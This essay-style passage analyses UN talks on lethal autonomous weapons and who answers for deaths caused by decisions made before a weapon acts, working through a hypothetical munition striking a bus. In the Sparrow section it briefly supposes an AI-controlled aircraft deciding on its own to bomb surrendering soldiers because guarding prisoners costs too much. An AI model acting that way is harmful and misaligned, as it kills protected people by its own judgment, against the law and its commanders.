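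The session transcript names some of the states that objected to the clause on changes to mission parameters. The United States called it problematic in both practice and law. Israel wanted to let a weapon change its parameters without a person's approval as long as the change did not violate international humanitarian law, because software might make lawful updates within preset limits. China feared that the clause would rule out authorisation given in advance. Belgium, by contrast, wanted to tighten the clause so that only a person operating the weapon could approve a change, saying that the weapon might otherwise send its request to somebody at the manufacturer.

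The clause was probably removed very late. On the afternoon of 4 September, Turkey was still explaining how it interpreted a paragraph about mission parameters, and the following week France listed limits on changing those parameters as missing.

Israel's objection has some merit, since a drone should not need human approval to change its route to avoid a missile. A clause limited to changes in targets, area and duration would have allowed such route changes while preventing the weapon from widening its own attack.

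### What governments say they agreed to

Turkey put its interpretation on record before joining the consensus. It said the phrase "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey reads the word "must" in the report as describing only obligations that each state already has. It also opposes using the report as a step towards a binding agreement.

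Russia also sees no need for new restrictions or bans. It told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should choose the forms and methods. The United States called the paragraphs on control a critical advance, and said the group had run out of time to agree on other matters, including when and how states should review modified weapons. China welcomed the report and called for a new mandate that everyone could accept.

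*How the UN Bought Time for the World to Understand Autonomous Weapons*, a Lieber Institute post, concludes that the report "does little more than reiterate" existing law. Turkey largely reads it the same way. But restating the law for a particular kind of weapon can still be useful, because it gives other governments something specific to ask about. A state that relies on indirect control now has to explain how its personnel can anticipate the weapon's effects.

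Campaigners wanted a firmer link between responsibility and control. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) had argued in March that people can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it. After the report's adoption, Human Rights Watch called the text significantly watered down but sufficient to begin negotiations. Three days earlier, it had urged delegations to adopt the fuller draft and to add the word "human" to both "judgement" and "control" (Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026)).

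### The review conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations grew as the expert group finished its work. By September 2025, 42 states had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 by August 2026, and the number reached 76 by the end of the final session. Seventy of these were parties to the CCW, or about 55 per cent of its members, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough to start negotiations.

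The parties met in Geneva from 16 November for their Seventh Review Conference, which is held every five years. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate for a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) set out. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that about 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

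The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. Over the next two years, a group of governmental experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The conference's president told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Under the mandate, the parties will instead "elaborate" an instrument.

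The United Nations disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. But the Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted one by the end of 2026. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and that Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

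The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to an October vote in the First Committee of the General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. In that vote, 163 states supported a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument, up from 156 the year before (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). No state has a veto in the First Committee, so the vote is a better measure than the outcome in Geneva of how many governments want an agreement. But the committee's resolutions do not bind states, and a vote for negotiations does not show what kind of control a government would accept.

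The new mandate goes beyond the previous one, which only required the experts to formulate elements. The experts also have time to return to the missing safeguards. Reviews of modified weapons may be the easiest place to start, because both France and the United States have named them as unfinished work. The American delegation also proposed subgroups on specific legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law to these weapons. Such exchanges could show what governments mean by indirect control, if they are willing to describe the tests and limits they use.

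## 2007 to 2026: who answers for decisions made in advance

If people control a weapon through decisions they make before it acts, somebody should answer for those decisions when it kills the wrong people. The law makes this difficult because war crimes usually require intent, and the people who design, test and approve weapons seldom intend to harm civilians. Philosophers were arguing about this problem seven years before the United Nations talks began.

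### Sparrow's argument

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an aircraft controlled by AI that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It may, for instance, have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asked who should face it instead, and argued that nobody fairly could:

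1. An army fights justly only if someone can answer for the people it kills. Otherwise it treats its enemies "like vermin", and it denies their relatives an explanation.
2. The programmers are not to blame unless they were negligent. If they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong target, the buyer accepted the risk. If the weapon learns from experience, they control its choices no more than parents control those of grown-up children.
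3. The commander is not to blame either. Officers answer for artillery shells that land off target, but a shell does not choose where to go. The more a machine chooses for itself, the less the commander's orders determine what it does.
4. Nobody can blame the machine, because blame makes sense only if punishment is possible, and punishment requires the ability to suffer. If a machine could truly suffer, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and there would be no moral gain in sending it to war.
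5. Since nobody can fairly answer for the deaths, it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compared these machines to child soldiers. Commanders do not fully control child soldiers, who make some of their own choices, but the children do not understand enough to deserve punishment. He accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still much like artillery, and that any war includes some accidental deaths for which nobody is to blame. He objected to weapons that would typically cause such deaths.

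He also doubted that human approval would solve the problem for long, because armies would drop it once it slowed them down. A pilot who acts on symbols produced by software also already depends on the software's assessment. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had depended on software in much the same way.

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias, who wrote about learning machines in general. According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, he said society must either use such machines and accept that nobody will answer for some of what they do, or give up their benefits.

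### Replies to Sparrow

The best reply to Sparrow addresses his claim about commanders. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) uses his own comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, is plainly responsible for killings by the children he armed. Giving someone a tool that requires skill and moral judgement they lack is negligent, like giving a learner driver the car keys and staying at home. By the same reasoning, officers who launch a machine that cannot recognise a surrender are responsible for what follows.

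Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* also rejects Sparrow's conclusion, arguing that the military chain of command already provides a way to share responsibility. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* holds that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle and that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent assumption.

Simpson and Müller base their own account on civil engineering. A regulator decides how reliable a bridge must be, for example that it must carry vehicles of up to five tons. The engineer has to build it to that standard, and drivers have to respect the limit. If the bridge collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because there was too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years destroys the bridge, perhaps nobody is to blame,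 because a stronger bridge would have wasted money that was needed elsewhere.

The regulator would set a standard for how reliably an autonomous weapon must attack only combatants. Engineers would have to meet that standard, and commanders would have to keep to the conditions it assumes. Simpson and Müller set two requirements for the standard. Enemy civilians must face a lower risk of unjust death from a force that includes the weapon than from an all-human force, and their risk from that force must also be as low as technology allows. The army's own soldiers may gain more, since they no longer face any risk, but the civilians are still safer than before.

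Some civilians would still die with no one to blame. Simpson and Müller accept this, and think the owner of a risky product may owe compensation even if selling it was justified. So they replace Sparrow's gap with a narrower one, which they consider tolerable.

Their account is convincing for a bridge, whose regulator has good reason to protect the people who cross it. But a government that sets the standard for its own weapons benefits from a lenient one, and the enemy's civilians cannot vote in its elections. It would also have to estimate both risks in wartime, when it often cannot find out whom its forces have killed.

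Existing weapons lack the kind of autonomy that Sparrow's argument depends on. A munition that compares camera images with a target profile has no goals of its own and does not weigh reasons. The more likely problem is that a weapon kills civilians even though several people each did an adequate job.

### A strike on a bus

Suppose a company builds a loitering munition that looks for military troop carriers. Government testers show its software 2,000 civilian vehicles, and it mistakes two for troop carriers. This just meets the contract's limit of 1 error in 1,000. But both were buses at dusk, and the test included only 40 of those, so the error rate for them was 1 in 20. The testers record this in an annex. An official reads the summary, which gives only the overall rate, and approves the munition for use on open roads.

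War breaks out a year later. A year after that, a commander launches the munition at dusk over a road that about ten buses use every evening. It hits a bus and kills 14 civilians. An operator was watching by video and had eight seconds to abort.

| Person | What they knew | What they could have changed | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training images included few buses at dusk | Added images, or blocked attacks in poor light | Compliance with the contract and national law; few direct duties under the law of armed conflict |
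| Tester | Two errors in 40 trials with buses at dusk | Put this in the summary, or asked for more trials | Compliance with national testing rules |
| Approving official | An overall error rate of 1 in 1,000 | Asked for results by vehicle and light, or approved daylight use only | A proper weapons review, which is the state's duty |
| Commander | The summary, the approved limits and the bus traffic | Waited for daylight, or chose another road | All feasible precautions to verify targets and spare civilians |
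| Operator | The software had labelled a blurred shape as a troop carrier | Aborted within eight seconds | Cancelling the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian |

The commander would put the chance of misidentifying at least one of ten buses at about 1 per cent using the summary's figure. With the annex's figure, the chance is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. The annex's figure is based on only two errors in 40 trials, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 17 per cent. That uncertainty was a reason to run more trials before approving the munition for use at dusk.

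The tester knew most about the danger but could not decide where soldiers would use the munition. The commander, who had that authority, did not know about the buses. The official is the most blameworthy of the five, because she had the authority to restrict the munition and could have asked for the annex. How much blame she deserves depends partly on whether anyone had taught her that an average can hide a weakness of this kind.

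If the commander had read the annex and launched anyway, she would deserve most of the blame. The company would deserve more blame than anyone in government if it had seen the same failure in its own trials and hidden it.

### Intent and recklessness

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, intentionally directing an attack against civilians is a war crime. The commander meant to attack troop carriers. The treaty's general rule on intent also covers people who know that a result will follow "in the ordinary course of events", but the court's judges have interpreted this as virtual certainty. A 40 per cent chance of hitting a bus is well below that, so the court would probably acquit even a commander who had read the annex.

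Other courts have accepted recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. In 2003 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo, and held that a "wilful" attack on civilians includes a reckless one. By that standard, a commander who knew about the annex might be guilty, but one who had read only the summary would not be, even if she was careless, because she did not know about the risk.

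The American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 shows how much criminal liability depends on intent. An aircraft crew mistook the hospital for a building held by the Taliban, and at least 42 people died. The US military's investigation found violations of the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but no war crime, because nobody involved had known that the building was a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative penalties, and none faced criminal charges. This obstacle to prosecution arose even though people made all the important decisions in the attack. Autonomous weapons could make it more common, because the commander often does not know which object the weapon will strike.

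Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, adds in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that programmers can say they could not have foreseen a failure in combat, especially if they do not fully understand how their software reaches its results. This defence would be weak for the tester in the bus case, who had seen the failure happen.

### Acts before the war

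An act is a war crime only if it is connected to an armed conflict, and the developer, the tester and the official finished their work a year before the war began. A prosecutor could argue that they assisted a war crime committed later, but if the commander is innocent, nobody committed one. The Rome Statute also generally requires a helper to act for the purpose of making the crime easier, and an engineer who wants the munition to hit troop carriers has no such purpose.

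A developer's work is easier to connect to a conflict once the war is under way. Companies now update military software during a conflict, often using data from the battlefield. If an engineer sent a commander a new version during the war, knowing that it confused buses with troop carriers, the connection would be clear, but the prosecutor would still have to prove intent.

National law can punish carelessness that is not a war crime, for instance as negligence in performing a military duty. This may be the most realistic charge in the bus case, but it usually applies only to people in uniform, so the commander and the operator would be easier to charge than the company's engineer.

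### Command responsibility

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for crimes they did not order if they knew or should have known that forces under their control were committing them, and failed to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent, so the doctrine looks useful for holding responsible a commander who never asked about buses.

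The doctrine of command responsibility applies to crimes by subordinates, and a munition cannot commit a crime because it has no intentions. A commander also cannot punish a munition. The doctrine could still apply further up the chain of command if a general should have known that one of his officers was committing crimes with these weapons.

Mako is inconsistent. He first argues that the doctrine fails for autonomous weapons because it assumes a human hierarchy, then calls it a key mechanism for holding commanders liable if they should have known that a system was likely to commit violations. The second statement is a proposal for new law, since it puts a machine in the place of a subordinate. The reform would be sensible because it would give commanders a strong reason to read the annex. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses legal scholar Neha Jain's wider survey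 of doctrines that could fill the gap.

Even a perfect case might never reach the International Criminal Court. The United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined it.

### State responsibility

A state can be responsible for the bus even if no individual is guilty. Additional Protocol I makes each party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and requires it to pay compensation for violations where appropriate. In 2022, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the United Nations expert group affirmed that a state is responsible for its wrongful acts involving autonomous weapons.

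Mako doubts that a weapon's unpredictable behaviour is easy to attribute to a state. This seems mistaken in the case of the bus, because a member of the armed forces launched the munition and that act is attributable to the state. Showing a violation is harder, since a reasonable mistake about a target may not be one. Here the state is in a weaker position than any of its officials. Its tester knew about the buses, its approving official could have restricted the munition, and its commander knew the road. A victim's lawyer could argue that the state as a whole failed to take feasible precautions, even though no single person had all the facts.

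State responsibility can also arise before a war, for instance if a government buys a weapon without reviewing it. Besides paying compensation, the state must stop a continuing violation and, where circumstances require, guarantee that it will not happen again. For a munition with faulty software, this could mean withdrawing every copy from use until engineers fix the fault.

*Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* points out that a case against an individual needs proof of a mental element, while a case against a state can rely on what its forces did and which precautions they omitted.

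Enforcement is the main weakness. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and the bus passengers' families cannot bring one. If they sue in their own country's courts, the other state can usually claim immunity. The families might never learn that the test annex exists, because it may be classified.

The families of those killed on Iran Air flight 655 had a government willing to take up their case. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two countries settled in 1996, almost eight years after the deaths, and the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. Because the case was settled, the court never ruled on whether the Vincennes had acted unlawfully.

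### Manufacturers and war torts

Some of the same families had also sued the United States and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis system. In 1992 an American appeals court dismissed their case, *Koohi v. United States*. American law bars claims against the government over combat activities in wartime, and the court held that the families could not sue the manufacturers instead.

American contractors have another defence, which the Supreme Court set out in 1988. A contractor is generally not liable for a design fault if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. In the bus case, the company met the limit of 1 error in 1,000. It did not mention the shortage of buses in its training images, but it could reply that the government's own tester had found the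 weakness. The company might therefore be able to use the annex that should have protected the passengers in its own defence.

If the United States stopped shielding manufacturers, as Mary Cummings proposed, they would have a financial reason to look for weaknesses the contract does not cover. But they might also raise their prices, or write such long lists of warnings that responsibility passed to the buyer whether or not anyone read them. Sparrow's argument allows for that transfer, since he thought a manufacturer was no longer to blame for a limitation it had disclosed.

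In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof argued that international law has an equivalent of criminal law in war crimes but also needs an equivalent of tort law, which makes people compensate those they harm. Under her proposal, states would be strictly liable for serious violations of the law of armed conflict by their autonomous weapons, even if nobody had intended the violations or been reckless. In 2022 she extended the proposal to all weapons and to harm from lawful attacks, because civilians injured in such attacks have no right to compensation.

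Under her later proposal, the families would have to show only that the state's munition hit the bus and that the passengers were civilians. They would not need the annex or proof of the commander's state of mind. The state would have a reason to prevent such strikes at whatever stage was cheapest, which in this case meant running more tests with buses at dusk.

Under this proposal, a rich state might treat compensation as an ordinary cost of war. A state that has to pay for dead civilians also has an incentive to call them combatants, so someone independent would have to decide which they were. No treaty establishes such a system, and the states with the most advanced weapons would have to agree to be sued.

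### The moral crumple zone

The operator with eight seconds to abort may get more of the blame than anyone who prepared the strike. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human operator of a complex system can absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it.

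One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but operators thought it was closed because of a light on the control panel, which showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made serious errors, and early accounts emphasised these over the panel's design.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators had found that she was looking at her phone, but Uber had also disabled the car's own emergency braking and relied on one person to watch a car that rarely required intervention.

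*From liability gaps to liability overlaps* treats such outcomes as liability gaps too, because it counts any mismatch between legal liability and moral responsibility as a gap, whether nobody is liable or the wrong person is. A government could therefore punish someone after every failed attack and still have a liability gap if it punished the wrong people.

The idea is a good explanation of the Patriot case, in which an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer nearest the launch. But operators do sometimes ignore clear warnings, and an investigator who assumed that they were always scapegoats would miss this. In the bus case, investigators should ask whether an attentive person with the operator's training and screen could have recognised a bus in eight seconds. They could measure this by showing the recording to other operators.

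### A name at every stage

Governments that rely on control in advance often answer these worries by pointing out that someone is in charge at every stage of a weapon's life. Ariel Conn and Ingvild Bode, who helped write the IEEE life cycle that the AutoPractices toolkit follows, make the fullest case for this approach in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* (2025). They argue that questions such as "what happens if the system misidentifies a target?" leave out the people who decided to build and deploy it. In their view, investigators should ask who was responsible at each stage and how responsibility passed from one stage to the next.

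Conn and Bode want decision-makers at any stage to be people who could be held accountable if their choices contributed to harm. They add five activities that continue throughout the life cycle: legal and ethical evaluation, transfers of responsibility and knowledge, training, testing and maintenance, and risk assessment. The transfer of knowledge failed in the bus case, where the tester's finding never reached the commander.

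They give a fair rule for protecting operators. Reviewers should ask whether the user was trained enough, whether the display presents data at a speed a person can follow, and whether the user understood the system's limits. If not, it may be unreasonable to hold the operator or even the commander accountable, and responsibility may belong to people at earlier stages. Conn and Bode recommend the Human Readiness Levels scale, which rates from 1 to 9 how ready a technology is for people to use. The Pentagon adopted a standard for it in 2025.

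There is some precedent for holding people responsible for decisions made before an attack. After the Belgrade embassy bombing, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others over the mistaken choice of target. None of the seven had been on the aircraft. But the error concerned one building and was only weeks old, so it was much easier to trace than a gap in training data would be.

The opposing view is that a long list of names leaves each person with too little responsibility. *Find the Gap* argues that modern organisations divide work among so many people that those harmed by an autonomous system can rarely call the people involved in it to account. In the bus case, all five named people have a defence. The developer may never learn that the strike happened, and if he does, he can say that his software met the contract. The tester can produce the annex, the official can produce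 the summary, and the commander can show that she kept to the approved limits.

This is a serious objection to the claim that naming decision-makers closes the gap. Naming them is still useful, because without their names nobody could have discovered how the warning was lost. Conn and Bode say only that early decision-makers "could and possibly should" be accountable, and they accept that this may require new law. Their approach improves accountability in the sense that decision-makers have to explain their decisions. It does little for criminal liability, because naming the official does not prove that she intended or knowingly risked the deaths.

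In *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Patrick Taylor Smith (2022), a philosopher at the US Naval Academy, proposes a way to share responsibility without making it trivial. He separates the different ways of holding people to account. A company might have to compensate the victims while a commander loses a promotion, and criminal punishment might be reserved for others. To decide what is fair, he suggests choosing the rules as if one did not know whether one would be the executive, the general or the young lieutenant who has to launch the weapon. A person in that position would reject rules that put either all or none of the blame on the lieutenant.

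Smith imagines participants from within the defence system. The bus passengers should be among them, since they have the most to lose. They would probably insist on compensation that did not depend on anyone's guilt, as Crootof proposes, and on giving someone the power to withdraw a faulty munition.

Smith also shows how far back responsibility might go. Defence consultants had shown him computer simulations that are used to study tactics and indirectly influence doctrine and procurement. The simulations contained no civilians, so a weapon could do very well in them and be chosen without anyone having asked what it would do near civilians.

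### What each view needs to work

| View | Records | Approvals | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each stage has someone who must answer | Each decision, and the known weaknesses passed on with it | A named person at every stage | Goes back from the strike through every stage, including the company |
| Some deaths are nobody's fault if the weapon meets a proper standard | Error rates in tests and in combat, compared with those of human forces | A regulator who sets the standard | Combines many strikes, because one strike cannot show the error rate |
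| Too many names spread the blame too thinly | What the person with final authority had read and asked | One official who can ground the weapon and answers for the whole process | Independent of the command and the manufacturer, with access for victims |
| The state should pay whoever is at fault | Which weapon hit what, and who was harmed | None needed for compensation | Establishes the cause and the victims' status |

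Assaad and Hepworth (2025) use "responsible AI" to mean systems whose developers' and users' actions can be traced across the whole life cycle. For the bus, that would mean keeping the software version, the training data, the full test results, the approved limits, the commander's order, the video and the software's confidence in the target. The munition destroys itself when it strikes, so it would have to transmit the video and the confidence level before impact. If jamming prevented this, investigators would need an exact copy of the software to reconstruct what it probably did. The records would also have to remain available after staff leave, since the tester might have left two years earlier.

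A signature shows that someone approved a weapon, but not that they understood it. A better form would require the official to list the worst results for any type of vehicle and lighting, and to explain why those results were acceptable. The official in the bus case could not have completed such a form without opening the annex. The form would also have to accompany the munition to the commander.

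Supporters and critics of the life-cycle view need many of the same records. They differ mainly on whether one person must be able to stop the process. Somebody should have both that power and the understanding that the tracing condition requires, because a tester who can only write an annex cannot prevent the strike.

### The accountability clause in the United Nations text

Under the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about autonomous weapons because they cannot transfer responsibility to machines. This "should be considered across the entire life cycle". States must ensure individual accountability in line with their existing obligations, including through a responsible chain of human command. They should provide understandable interfaces, guidance and training. They must also act to prevent and suppress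 violations by people under their jurisdiction, and have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of the law of armed conflict and to act on the results.

The clause rules out the excuse that the munition made the decision. Its reference to the life cycle also lets other governments ask about the tester and the official as well as the commander. But it would not change the outcome of a trial, because it creates no new crime, does not lower the standard of intent, does not treat machines as subordinates, and leaves state immunity in place. It also gives the bus passengers' families no right to compensation or to see the annex. According to the United Nations transcript, France reminded delegates in September 2026 that the text was not a treaty. "Must" therefore has legal force only where it repeats a duty states already have.

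On 3 September the chair revised the last paragraphs of the draft, which probably include part of the accountability clause. He said the changes better reflected states' varying obligations, and that one paragraph now contained only the essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". Armenia welcomed the fact that the revised draft kept human responsibility and accountability. The report adopted the next day dropped the traceability requirement, which would have helped investigators most.

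In August the ICRC had linked traceability, along with predictability and reliability, to the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Traceability matters here because, without knowing why the munition selected the bus, nobody can tell whether the strike was a rare error or whether the munition would hit the next bus at dusk too.

Even the December wording covered only incidents that "may involve violations", so a government could avoid an investigation by classifying the bus strike as a technical malfunction from the start. The group that will develop the new instrument over the next two years could prevent this by requiring an investigation whenever an autonomous weapon hits something its users did not intend to attack.
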